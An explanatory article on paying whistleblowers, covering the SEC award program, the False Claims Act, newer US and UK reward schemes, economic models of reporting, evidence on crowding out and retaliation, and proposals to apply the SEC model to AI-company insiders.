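# Paying whistleblowers: the SEC award program, the False Claims Act and proposals for AI

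## What it means to pay whistleblowers

Under a whistleblower reward program, a government pays people who report lawbreaking, usually with a share of the money it recovers from the lawbreaker. The United States runs the best-known programs, and two of them have served as models for most of the rest. One is the award program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the stock and bond markets. The other is the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute that lets private people sue anyone who defrauds the federal government and keep part of the money recovered.

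In 1985 the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing as a current or former member of an organization disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act on them. Much later research uses this definition. It includes a nurse who reports billing fraud to the hospital's compliance office and an engineer who goes to a newspaper. Neither would earn a reward for that alone, because reward programs pay only for reports to a government about breaches of particular laws.

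In another respect the programs are broader than the definition, because they also pay people who never worked for the organization. Customers and trading partners can claim under the US commodities program, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). One of the videos that the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), describes in *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants* is for the employees, relatives, friends and acquaintances of rich people and businesses. Most of the argument for rewards nevertheless concerns insiders, the people who know of wrongdoing through work in or with the organization that commits it. A tip is information about a suspected violation given to an authority. A reward is any payment for a tip, and agencies that follow the SEC's pattern call theirs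 an award.

### Permission, protection and payment

Debates about whistleblowers often run together three policies that solve different problems.

Permission removes the legal barriers to speaking. Many employees have signed confidentiality agreements, and an employer can sue over a leaked trade secret. Since 2016, US federal law has protected people from trade-secret claims when they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation. A rule like this makes a tip lawful but doesn't help someone who loses their job over it.

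Protection deals with that loss by forbidding retaliation, meaning dismissal, harassment or other punishment by the employer, and by giving the victim a remedy or the state a power to act. The SEC, for example, can take legal action against employers who retaliate, and it lists this power separately from its awards. Even when protection works perfectly, it at most puts insiders back where they stood before they reported.

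Payment can leave whistleblowers better off than if they had kept quiet, and a government owes it whether or not the employer retaliated. The payment depends on the value of the information and, in most programs, on how much money the case brings in.

Real programs can offer a reporting channel, awards or protections without offering all three. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, has announced a proposed rule for its own program that treats reporting procedures, awards and protections as separate items. It already takes tips but will start to process and pay awards only once the rule is final, according to Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026), so a bank employee who writes to FinCEN today has a channel but no settled claim to money. HMRC accepts anonymous reports but never pays for them. It also refuses rewards to civil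 servants who learned of the evasion while in government employment and to anyone legally required to disclose the information or keep it secret, though it still urges these people to report in *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*. Protection for British employees comes from a separate law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, which offers no reward.

### Two ways to pay

In the agency model, an insider brings a tip to a public authority, which decides whether to investigate, gathers the evidence, brings the case and collects the monetary sanctions (the fines, repaid profits and interest that the violator owes). If the tip led to a successful case, the authority pays the insider an award. The SEC's terms are typical. The information must be original, the case must end in sanctions of more than $1 million, and the award is between 10% and 30% of the money that the SEC collects.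 The insider never becomes a party to the case. That spares them the cost of a lawsuit and makes it easier to keep their name secret, but it also means that they get nothing if the agency sets the tip aside.

In the other model, the insider goes to court. A private person, called the relator, brings a qui tam lawsuit on the government's behalf in return for a share of the proceeds. The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly claims federal money under false pretenses liable for three times the damage plus penalties. When a relator sues under the act, the Justice Department may take over the case, which lawyers call intervention, or leave the relator to pursue it alone. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, a relator who wins typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, and relators filed a record 1,297 new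 qui tam suits that year.

The main attraction of qui tam is that a good case can proceed even if the government is too uninterested or overworked to act. Its main limit is that somebody must have cheated the government of money. The False Claims Act does not cover a company that deceives its shareholders, or one that endangers the public, without ever billing the government. A legislature can attach an agency award to almost any law, but the usual percentage formula yields nothing unless violators pay large sums. Both limits matter a good deal for extending these models beyond fraud.

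### From 1863 to 2011

English law had allowed qui tam suits for centuries before Congress turned to them in the Civil War. Contractors were selling the Union Army bad goods at inflated prices, and the government had few investigators. The False Claims Act of 1863 let any private person, known as a relator, sue a cheating contractor and keep half of the recovery. In 1943, after relators had filed suits that copied the government's criminal charges, Congress cut their share and barred suits based on information the government already had. The act was rarely used for the next four decades. In 1986, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa led Congress in reviving it with amendments that raised the relator's share, tripled the damages and added a remedy for retaliation.

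Tax rewards are almost as old. From 1867 the Treasury could pay informers at its discretion, and the amounts were unpredictable. A law of December 2006 created a Whistleblower Office inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and required the agency to pay awards in its larger cases. The IRS's *Whistleblower Office Annual Report* for fiscal 2024 still describes awards as "in some cases mandatory". The IRS credits the program with more than $8 billion in recoveries since 2007.

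The SEC had run a small bounty scheme since the late 1980s, but it covered only insider trading and had paid just a handful of people. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the agency a much broader program, with a fixed range for awards, and created a similar one at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the derivatives markets. The SEC adopted its rules in May 2011, and the CFTC published its own, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protection* (2011), that August. The SEC has since paid out over $2.2 billion, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblowers Welcomed*.

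### Other programs

Most of the programs that governments have added since then follow the agency model. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Program | Start | Who pays | Share or cap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commodities and derivatives | 2010 (rules 2011) | CFTC, from its Customer Protection Fund | 10–30% of sanctions collected; case must exceed $1 million | Paying |
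| US tax | 2006 | IRS | Generally 15–30% of proceeds collected | Paying |
| US money laundering and sanctions | 2020 (rule proposed 2026) | Treasury, from a $300 million revolving fund | 10–30% of penalties collected | Taking tips, not yet paying |
| US corporate crime | 2024 | Justice Department, Criminal Division | Discretionary share of forfeited assets; forfeiture must exceed $1 million | Taking tips; three-year pilot |
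| US antitrust | 2025 | Justice Department, with the US Postal Service | First award: $1 million on a $3.28 million fine | Made its first payment in January 2026 |
| US health care and benefits fraud | 2026 | Justice Department, Fraud Division | $10,000–30,000 | Opened on 20 October; three-year pilot |
| UK tax | 2025 | HMRC | 15–30% of tax collected; at least £1.5 million | Open to reports |

Some of these governments commit themselves much more firmly than others. The CFTC can choose the percentage, but it must award a qualifying whistleblower between 10% and 30%. The minimum for US tax awards is less firm, and Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS adds its support to informant protections on National Whistleblower Day* (2025) says only that they "generally" fall between 15% and 30%. HMRC guarantees nothing. Even so, its new scheme differs greatly from the previous one, which, according to Clifford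 Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025), had no set formula and paid about £1 million in total in the 2023/24 tax year. The law firm describes the new scheme as modelled on the American tax program.

Awards are less certain under the Justice Department's corporate crime program, because the department decides on them in its sole discretion. The program began on 1 August 2024 to cover offences that the existing programs missed. It pays for tips about money laundering itself, for example, while FinCEN's program deals with banks that fail to keep records or report suspicious payments. In May 2025 the department rewrote the guidance to fit the Trump administration's enforcement priorities, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025), and the list of covered crimes now includes tariff fraud and immigration offences by companies. In October 2026, more than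 two years after the launch, the department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page still listed the award claim forms as "available soon". Insiders who came forward in 2024 therefore could not be sure that the case would succeed or that the program would pay them if it did.

Its antitrust counterpart has moved faster. The department and the Postal Service announced the program in July 2025 and a first payment on 29 January 2026, according to Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report* (2026). The $1 million award was about 30% of the criminal fine. The Postal Service is involved because the offence must have some link to the mail, though ordinary mailings connected to the scheme can be enough, as the law-firm alert *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) explains. One payment shows that the program can pay whistleblowers, but it is little evidence of how many cartels the program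 will uncover.

Percentage awards are often slow because an agency cannot share money before it has collected it, and HMRC warns that years may pass between a report and a reward. A CFTC rule that took effect on 16 October 2026 is meant to reduce delays. When the agency collects up to about $16.66 million, it now presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30%, for an award of up to about $5 million. The presumption does not apply if the person shared the blame for the violation, delayed the report unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal compliance system. The agency estimates from its own history that about 82% of successful claims could qualify, and it hopes to clear a backlog because staff will no longer have to argue over each percentage, the National Law Review reports. In November the agency awarded more than $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's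 *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

The Justice Department's new fraud program pays $10,000 to $30,000, rather than a percentage, for a tip that leads to criminal charges. It pays shortly after prosecutors file the charges, without waiting for a conviction. The Justice Department (2026) argues that this gives whistleblowers more certainty about the amount and the date. They also remain eligible for a larger reward if the case ends in heavy penalties or forfeiture. The tip must be voluntary, original and in writing, and people who took an active part in the fraud cannot claim. Payment is also discretionary in this program, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Raises the Stakes* notes, so a whistleblower who qualifies may still receive nothing. The sums may suit a day-care worker who has seen false invoices, but they are small compared with what a senior employee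 would risk by reporting. The program opened in October 2026 and has no results yet.

FinCEN's program has the opposite problem. Its awards are generous, but its rules are late. Congress authorized the program in 2020 and strengthened it in 2022, but the Treasury published its proposed rule only on 1 April 2026. McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) describes a revolving fund of $300 million that would pay the awards, so whistleblowers would not depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

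Canada and South Korea also offer to pay whistleblowers. The Canada Revenue Agency opened its Offshore Tax Informant Program in 2014, offering 5% to 15% of the federal tax it collected if that tax came to more than C$100,000. In 2016 the Ontario Securities Commission, a provincial regulator, began offering awards in the same percentage range for tips about securities violations, with a ceiling of C$5 million. South Korea's anti-corruption authority has been able to pay for reports of corruption since the early 2000s, and for years its ceiling was 3 billion won, roughly $2 million. SEC awards have no fixed dollar ceiling, and the largest so far was $279 million.

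The IRS quotes Erick Martinez, acting director of its Whistleblower Office, as saying that tips bring information the agency "would not otherwise know about". Regulators have the same problem with AI companies, whose employees see test results and internal decisions that outsiders don't. Several authors have therefore proposed copying the SEC model for AI companies.

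## How a reward changes an insider's decision

Economists usually model an insider as someone who compares what a report would bring with what it would cost. Let p be the chance that a tip ends in a paid reward, s the share of the money that goes to the whistleblower, F the sanctions that the government collects, q the chance of retaliation and L the loss that retaliation would cause. An insider who cares only about money reports when

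p × s × F > q × L

An insider gains financially from reporting when the expected reward exceeds the expected loss. In an invented example, an engineer knows of a fraud that would bring $30 million in sanctions, and the program pays 20%, so her reward would be $6 million. She estimates a 50% chance of retaliation and $2 million in damage to her career if it happens, an expected loss of $1 million. Reporting pays if her chance of receiving the reward is above one in six, or about 17%.

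Even a one-in-six chance of an award can be hard to reach, because the agency must pick up the tip, prove the case, collect the money and accept that the tip qualifies. If it pursues one good tip in four and collects in two-thirds of the cases it pursues, p, the chance of an award, is exactly one in six, and the engineer's expected payoff is the same for reporting as for staying silent.

Governments can try to change any of these terms. If anonymity halves the chance of retaliation, the engineer's break-even p falls to about 8%. Raising her share from 20% to 30% lowers it only to 11%. A small fixed payment hardly helps her. Even if she were certain to get the $30,000 maximum in the Justice Department's new fraud program, it would cover her expected loss only if the chance of retaliation were below 1.5%.

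The inequality also makes reporting look better than it is, because it leaves out delay and risk. Retaliation tends to come within months and the reward after years. If she discounts future money at 5% a year and waits five years, the $6 million is worth about $4.7 million to her today, and the break-even p rises to 21%. Even without discounting, at the break-even p of one in six, she has a 42% chance of losing the $2 million and getting nothing, if retaliation is equally likely whether or not the case succeeds. Few people would risk their career on a bet that only breaks even on average.

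### Conscience, grudges and delay

Some people report even when they expect to lose more than they gain. We can allow for this by adding M, the value an insider puts on doing the right thing, to the left side of the inequality. If the engineer thinks her chance of a reward is only 5%, her expected reward is $300,000, and she will report only if M exceeds $700,000. Without a reward, M would have to exceed $1 million. A reward can therefore persuade people who already have a strong reason to speak, even when it would not be enough by itself.

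*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found signs of a moral motive in at least 26 of 30 well-known cases. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal channel that could have paid them, so the sample is good evidence that conscience can be enough, but we can learn little from it about what money adds. The sum above also assumes that M stays the same when a government offers money, an assumption that experiments on crowding out try to test.

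Insiders' motives also matter for the agency's policy. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) turned competing psychological theories of whistleblowing into rules of behavior. For each theory, they asked how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how heavily it should punish the violators it finds that way. The best policy depended on the theory, but in general it involved neither the highest possible penalties nor routine pursuit of every tip, even when pursuit cost nothing.

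An agency that always punishes to the maximum could lose tips from public-spirited insiders and gain them from vengeful ones. An insider who wants to protect the public may keep quiet about a small breach if the fine would close the plant. One who wants to hurt the employer would welcome a ruinous fine and may report trivial breaches. One who reports to clear her conscience may not much care what the agency does next. Heyes and Kapur's model does not include rewards, so it cannot be used to work out how much to pay. But it is a reason not to design a program around a single motive. Beri and Baker saw signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases, often alongside other motives.

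A reward can also make an insider wait to report. *Whistle Blowing* (Depoorter and De Mot, 2004) analyzes the incentives that the False Claims Act creates, and *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) summarizes its argument about delay. The whistleblower earns nothing until the evidence is good enough, so it makes sense to keep collecting it. The reward also grows with the damage. Suppose that letting the fraud the engineer knows about run for another year would raise the sanctions from $30 million to $45 million, and her reward from $6 million to $9 million. Leaving retaliation aside, waiting gives her the higher expected reward as long as the chance that someone else reports first during that year is below one in three. If she is the only witness, her conscience is her only reason to report sooner.

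A government can discourage insiders from delaying by offering less to those who do so without good reason. Since October 2026, a CFTC rule has denied them the presumption of a 30% award. The chance that another insider will report first may also discourage delay. Bigus and Momsen cite figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, in which the median fraud lasted eight months at organizations that offered rewards and 13 months elsewhere. Those rewards came from employers, and employers that offer them may also have better controls, so the gap is at most weak evidence that rewards lead to faster reporting.

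A government reward also affects reporting inside the company. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), the probability of internal reporting first rises as the reward grows, then falls to zero. It may rise because managers take a complaint more seriously when the employee could report it to the government for a reward instead. It falls because, once the reward is large enough, employees go straight to the government. The best reward in the model balances internal reports, which can prevent a violation, against external ones, which deter violations.

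### How large the reward should be

The engineer's inequality gives the smallest reward that would persuade one person to report. A government has the harder task of working out what probability of being reported would deter an employer from breaking the law, and what it would cost to reach that probability. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, addressed this with a model of one employer and one employee. The employer chooses whether to break the law. The employee chooses whether to report, suffers personally for reporting, and can also accuse an innocent employer, with some chance of success. Givati then looked for the reward that leaves society as a whole best off.

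That reward rises with the violator's gain, because a more tempting violation takes a higher risk of exposure to deter, and a higher risk of exposure takes a larger reward. It also depends on how large the gain is relative to the sanction. Minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones because the law punishes them lightly, as Givati (2017) points out in *Of Snitches and Riches*. A company that stands to gain $5 million and risks a $30 million fine must face a one-in-six chance of paying the fine to be deterred. If it stands to gain $1 million and risks only a $2 million fine, the chance must be one in two.

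The best reward also rises with how much the whistleblower stands to lose. Givati suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, who has less of a career ahead. But when the whistleblower would lose a great deal, the best reward in the model drops to zero, because society is better off tolerating the violation than having the whistleblower bear that loss.

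Beri and Baker cite Givati in support of paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the usual 10% to 30%, since both the gains from breaking AI rules and the careers at stake are large. They mention only the part of Givati's curve where the reward rises, not the part where it drops. The drop applies only when the whistleblower's loss is large compared with the damage from the violation. A ruined career might outweigh the harm from a late safety filing, but probably not the harm from a disaster.

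Rewards should also rise when true reports often fail, whether because the agency is overloaded or because it doesn't believe them. If p falls in the engineer's decision, something else on the left side has to go up. Givati found that none of the factors in the SEC and IRS rules for setting award percentages matched those in the model.

The model also supports the broader claim that rewards are a better way to enforce the law than hiring investigators when the risk of false reports is small. Hiring investigators uses labor that could do something else, whereas a reward only transfers money. This argument is fair for finding violations but less convincing for proving them, since somebody still has to check the tips.

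### When false reports do harm

Critics often object that rewards invite lies. Those lies weaken deterrence only if they lead to a fine. A company compares what it expects to pay if it breaks the law with what it expects to pay if it obeys. A false tip that the agency throws out changes neither amount, but one that ends in a fine makes obeying the law more expensive, which gives the company less reason to obey.

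*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models when an employee gains from making a false report. In the model, an employee who wins the case collects a reward, and one who loses pays a penalty for a false accusation. The employee reports whenever the odds of winning exceed the ratio of the penalty to the reward.

Suppose courts convict 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. The odds of winning are then four to one for a true accusation and one to nine for a false one. An accusation is worth making if those odds are higher than the ratio of the penalty for losing to the reward for winning. With a reward of $6 million and a penalty of $500,000, the ratio is one to twelve, so even a false accusation is worth making. If the penalty is $1 million, the ratio is one to six, and only true accusations are worth making. If the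 penalty were more than four times the reward, nobody would report anything.

The same numbers can be used to work out how much false reports would weaken deterrence. If the fine is $30 million and employees report only real violations, a company that breaks the law expects to pay $24 million, so it will do so only for a larger gain. If employees accuse the company whether or not it breaks the law, it expects to pay $24 million when guilty and $3 million when innocent, so breaking the law is worthwhile for any gain above $21 million. If nobody reports and the violation would not be discovered another way, any gain makes it worthwhile. In this example, false reports weaken deterrence much less than silence does, and they would not weaken it at all if courts never convicted the innocent.

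Retaliation raises the minimum reward needed to bring in reports. If reporting costs the employee $1 million in retaliation and the penalty for losing is also $1 million, a reward below $1.5 million brings no reports, true or false. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards need criminal penalties for fabrication, since few employees could pay a fine big enough to offset the chance of winning millions. They also advise against reward programs in countries where courts make many mistakes. In their basic model, however, an employee who tells the truth and loses pays the same penalty as a liar, whereas a perjury law punishes only those who knowingly lie.

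Failed accusations also do damage that neither inequality includes. They take up investigators' time, which lowers p for everyone else. If they become public, they can also hurt an innocent company's reputation, a loss that Givati leaves out, as Bigus and Momsen point out. This is a reason to keep tips secret until an agency has checked them. Bigus and Momsen also cite a study by Kuang, Lee and Qin in which only 237 of 770 outside reports of financial misconduct at listed US companies were substantiated between 2004 and 2014. Some of the other 533 may have come from honest insiders who misread the books or lacked proof.

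### Why the reward must stay below the sanction

A reward larger than the sanction could lead people to break the law to collect it. If the government paid $36 million for a tip that led to a $30 million fine, a company and one of its employees could arrange a violation, report it, pay the fine and split the remaining $6 million. Beri and Baker therefore treat the sanction as the upper limit for any reward. The limit also applies to fine-insured bounties, a proposal in which violators' fines fund large rewards and insurance guarantees that the fines are paid.

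Existing programs cap awards at 30%, far below that level. But a company that expects the authorities to find out anyway could have a friendly employee file first and hand back part of the award, in effect reducing its fine.

Under this limit, the violator stands to lose more than the whistleblower stands to gain, so it can afford to bribe one insider to stay silent. Suppose the engineer's report has a 50% chance of success. The company then expects the report to cost it $15 million. The engineer expects a reward of $3 million, less $1 million in retaliation costs, so any bribe above $2 million is worth more to her than reporting. Buccirossi and colleagues worry that internal complaint channels make such bribes easy, because an employee who uses one tells management whom to pay. They argue that no program should require whistleblowers to report inside the company first.

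Bribery becomes more expensive as more people know about the crime. At $2 million each, the company could silence seven insiders for $14 million, but silencing eight would cost more than the sanctions it expects to pay. It also cannot sue anyone for breaking a promise to hide a crime.

### How long a group can keep a secret

Even without bribes or rewards, a secret gets harder to keep as more people share it. If each of n people independently has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^n, so the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.98^n. The table compares this with a case in which a reward has doubled each person's chance to 4%.

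| People who know | At least one reports, at 2% each | At least one reports, at 4% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 33% | 56% |
| 50 | 64% | 87% |
| 200 | 98% | Over 99% |

A reward nearly doubles the chance of exposure when only five people know, but makes little difference when 200 know, because someone will probably talk anyway. The employer can more easily guess who talked in a group of five, though, so q is higher and a given reward will persuade fewer people to report.

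The calculation's weak point is its assumption that people decide independently. Colleagues work under the same managers and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. Doubt that anyone would act on the tip discouraged reporting in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, and fear of retaliation did so in at least 43%. Such doubts and fears tend to affect a whole workforce at once. Suppose that in half of all organizations nobody would ever report, and that in the other half each person has a 4% chance of reporting. The average is still 2%, but the chance that someone in a group of 50 speaks up is about 44% instead of 64%.

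People may also leave the reporting to each other. If the chance that each person reports falls from 2% to 1% when the group grows from 50 to 100, the larger group is no more likely to produce a whistleblower. Employers can also choose whom they trust. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) examines a model in which an employer may turn away a productive worker for fear that the worker will report a violation. The people who learn a secret may therefore be the ones least likely to reveal it, and larger rewards would give employers more reason to choose them carefully.

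### The race to report first, and paying accomplices

Rewards can make fraud harder to keep secret by making each insider's decision depend on what the others might do. Programs that pay for original information usually favor whoever brings it first, so an insider who suspects that a colleague is about to report has a reason to hurry. The engineer in the earlier example could profit from waiting a year only while the chance that someone else would report first was below one in three. That chance rises with each new person who learns of the fraud, and each of them knows that the others are also wondering who might report first.

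This pressure is strongest among accomplices. Suppose an accomplice faces a personal fine of $3 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that the authorities will uncover the fraud. Silence costs him $300,000 on average. Confessing without a promise of leniency would make the $3 million fine nearly certain and end his illegal income. With immunity, confessing instead spares him the expected $300,000 loss, and a reward adds to that gain. Depoorter and De Mot note that the best witnesses to fraud and corruption often took part themselves, which is why prosecutors so often have to offer immunity or money.

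The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo analyzed the effect of rewards in a 2004 paper on illegal partnerships such as price-fixing cartels. As Buccirossi and colleagues summarize it, rewarding the first partner to confess with money from the others' fines makes the partners distrust each other. In theory, such a reward can deter the crime completely, without inspections and with limited fines.

Laboratory experiments support part of this. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten had volunteers play companies that could fix prices. Bonuses for reporting produced the most whistleblowing but did not lower prices compared with offering no incentive. Bigoni and colleagues let the players meet repeatedly so they could learn. Amnesty for the first to confess led to fewer cartels, but the surviving ones charged higher prices. When the first to confess also received a reward, reporting rates were very high and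 collusion broke down faster and faster. The volunteers played for small stakes and risked neither prison nor their careers, so the experiments are better evidence about distrust between cartel members than about how many real cartels would collapse.

Paying accomplices can encourage violations, because someone who can count on immunity and a reward has less to fear from joining one and may even start one in order to report it. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) examines the related question of how severely to punish the company and the employee when the employee confesses to an act that benefited the employee but harmed the employer and society. Leniency toward employees who confess lowers the penalty they can expect for the act, but it also makes the act riskier for an employer to tolerate.

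Existing programs mostly exclude only the worst offenders. Under the False Claims Act, a relator convicted for a part in the fraud gets nothing, and a judge can cut the share of one who planned and started it. The Justice Department's new fraud program is stricter and excludes anyone who took an active part. Excluding participants makes it harder for people to profit from their own crimes, but it also turns away useful witnesses. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases had some part in the wrongdoing, and in a small conspiracy the participants may be the only people who know about it.

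## Motives, retaliation and legal protection

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 relators from 17 qui tam cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. All 26 received a share of the recovery, with a median of $3 million after legal fees and taxes, but all said the prospect of a reward had not motivated them to join the lawsuit. Eleven cited their integrity, seven cited public safety, seven wanted to bring wrongdoers to justice, and five feared being blamed if someone else exposed the fraud.

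Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm that defends companies, doubted this conclusion and pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that reported several drug makers and had just received $155.6 million in relator awards. But Ven-a-Care sued as an outsider, so its awards are weak evidence of why employees report. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) made the fairer criticism that the study only summarized conversations. Kesselheim and colleagues warned that people may misremember their motives or describe them too favorably, and that the study included only relators who won.

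The relators' actions are better evidence of their motives than their stated reasons, though the accounts of both come from the interviews. Of the 22 who worked for the company they sued, 18 first complained to their superiors or through an internal channel. Only six of the 26 had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others sued after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends urged them to. The reward may still have mattered at that stage, because relators' lawyers usually work for a share of it, and without it some relators might not have found a lawyer to take the case.

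### Whether money weakens conscience

If conscience drives most insiders, offering them money could backfire. A payment can weaken the moral reasons for an act or make the act look mercenary, an effect economists and psychologists call crowding out. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, tested this with survey experiments on a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees, comparing responses to rewards, protection from retaliation, a legal duty to report and liability for keeping quiet. In some cases, offering a reward led to less reporting. Feldman and Lobel argue that the risk is greatest when the misconduct already offends the employee's ethics, because money then adds little and may weaken the existing motive.

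Feldman and Lobel's respondents were answering questions about imagined situations, and they may have understated how much money would move them. The study also found a "holier-than-thou" effect, in which people think themselves more ethical than others. Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem by paying real money. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) had volunteers play employees who could report a manager whose misconduct harmed the public. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken the motivation that came from expecting others' approval or disapproval.

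The strongest evidence of crowding out comes from a field experiment. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2022) surveyed 2,040 employees of 151 Afghan schools by telephone and asked which colleagues had been absent from work. He offered a random half money for each absence they reported. Separately, he told some employees that the ministry might see the reports and punish the absentees, and promised the others that it would not.

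When colleagues could be punished, 15% of employees offered no reward reported somebody, compared with 10% of those who could earn one. When colleagues could not be punished, the reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. The employees were therefore willing to take money for information and to report colleagues who might be punished, but less willing to do both at once. In the terms of the engineer's inequality, when punishment was possible, the reward reduced M, the value of doing the right thing, by more than it added in cash.

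In interviews a few months later, about 42% of respondents thought it wrong to report absent colleagues for no reward, and 69% had reservations about doing it for pay. Rewards reduced reporting only in schools where most employees disapproved of paid reports. The rewards did not make reports less accurate.

Fiorin's rewards were worth a few hours' work, and he does not rule out that larger ones would have increased reporting. The employees were also informing on named colleagues in small, close communities. An insider who reports a company to the SEC may feel less guilt, because the company pays the fine, unless the report could also send a colleague to prison. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) briefly reviews the experiments and lists both results, along with an experiment by Schmolke and Utikal in which rewards, fines for silence and orders to report all increased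 whistleblowing. The findings on crowding out are mixed mainly because the experiments tested different situations, and none of them offered rewards close to the size of an SEC award.

### What reporting costs

The relators in the drug cases suffered serious harm before they received any award. Eighteen of the 22 insiders said their company had put pressure on them. Managers moved one salesperson to a harder territory, which made it look as if her work had got worse. Four insiders said they were offered promotions or money to drop the matter, the kind of bribe that economic models predict. Five lost their jobs, and five said other employers had blacklisted them. At least eight suffered devastating financial losses, and one described losing two houses, his cars and his retirement savings.

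Thirteen of the 26 relators reported stress-related illnesses, and six reported divorce or serious family conflict. The cases took 4.9 years on average. Afterwards, only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry, while none of the four outsiders had changed jobs. Most of the relators thought the reward was small for what they had been through, although 22 still felt that reporting had been important. People whose cases failed probably fared worse, since they bore similar risks and received no money. Beri and Baker found that between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers faced retaliation in 30 well-known cases, but that sample also leaves out most failed cases.

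Expecting retaliation affects whether people report. Three-quarters of the Afghan employees expected problems if they reported a colleague, and those who expected problems were about eight percentage points less likely to report. That is only a correlation, because timid people may both expect trouble and keep quiet. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used American unemployment insurance for a better test. When unemployment benefits rise sharply, workers lose less income if they lose their jobs, but the reward for reporting stays the same.

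Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. In the engineer's inequality, higher benefits reduce L, the loss from retaliation, so more people report.

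### Anonymous tips and agreements to keep quiet

Whistleblowers are best protected from retaliation if their employer never learns who reported. They can file with the SEC anonymously, but only through a lawyer, who submits the tip and deals with the agency's staff. They must reveal their identity to the SEC before it will pay an award. The agency must keep identifying information confidential, with some exceptions, such as when a defendant is entitled to see it as evidence in court.

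Anonymity offers little protection to people who have already complained inside the company. Several of the drug-company relators found that filing a lawsuit under seal did little to hide their identity, because their earlier complaints made them the obvious suspects. Most insiders in the study had made such complaints, so the problem is probably common.

Employers can also try to stop tips in advance through contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17, in effect since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule against a confidentiality agreement in 2015, when the engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign statements warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed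 the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not have to show that KBR had ever used the threat. In 2024, J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million over agreements it had asked clients to sign.

The rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law, so it may not cover an agreement that keeps an employee from talking to a journalist, or from warning the public about a danger that involves no securities violation. This limit matters for AI companies' non-disclosure agreements.

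### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Employees who face retaliation for reporting securities violations can seek remedies under two federal laws. Congress passed the first, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, and the second, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that count | To a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | To the SEC |
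| Where the employee starts | Complaint to the Labor Department | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Usual deadline | 180 days | Six years |
| Back pay | The pay lost, with interest | Twice the pay lost, with interest |
| Other remedies | Reinstatement, legal costs, special damages | Reinstatement, legal costs |

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the agency. A property company had fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not gone to the SEC, and he sued under Dodd-Frank because he had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. The SEC's own rule would have protected him, since it covered employees who reported internally.

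An employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection must therefore report to the SEC before the employer retaliates. But many companies want problems handled internally first, and most insiders usually try that before going to a regulator. *Whistleblowing in the Compliance Era*, by Boles, Eisenstadt and Pacella, identifies another gap, in the protection of would-be whistleblowers who have not yet reported.

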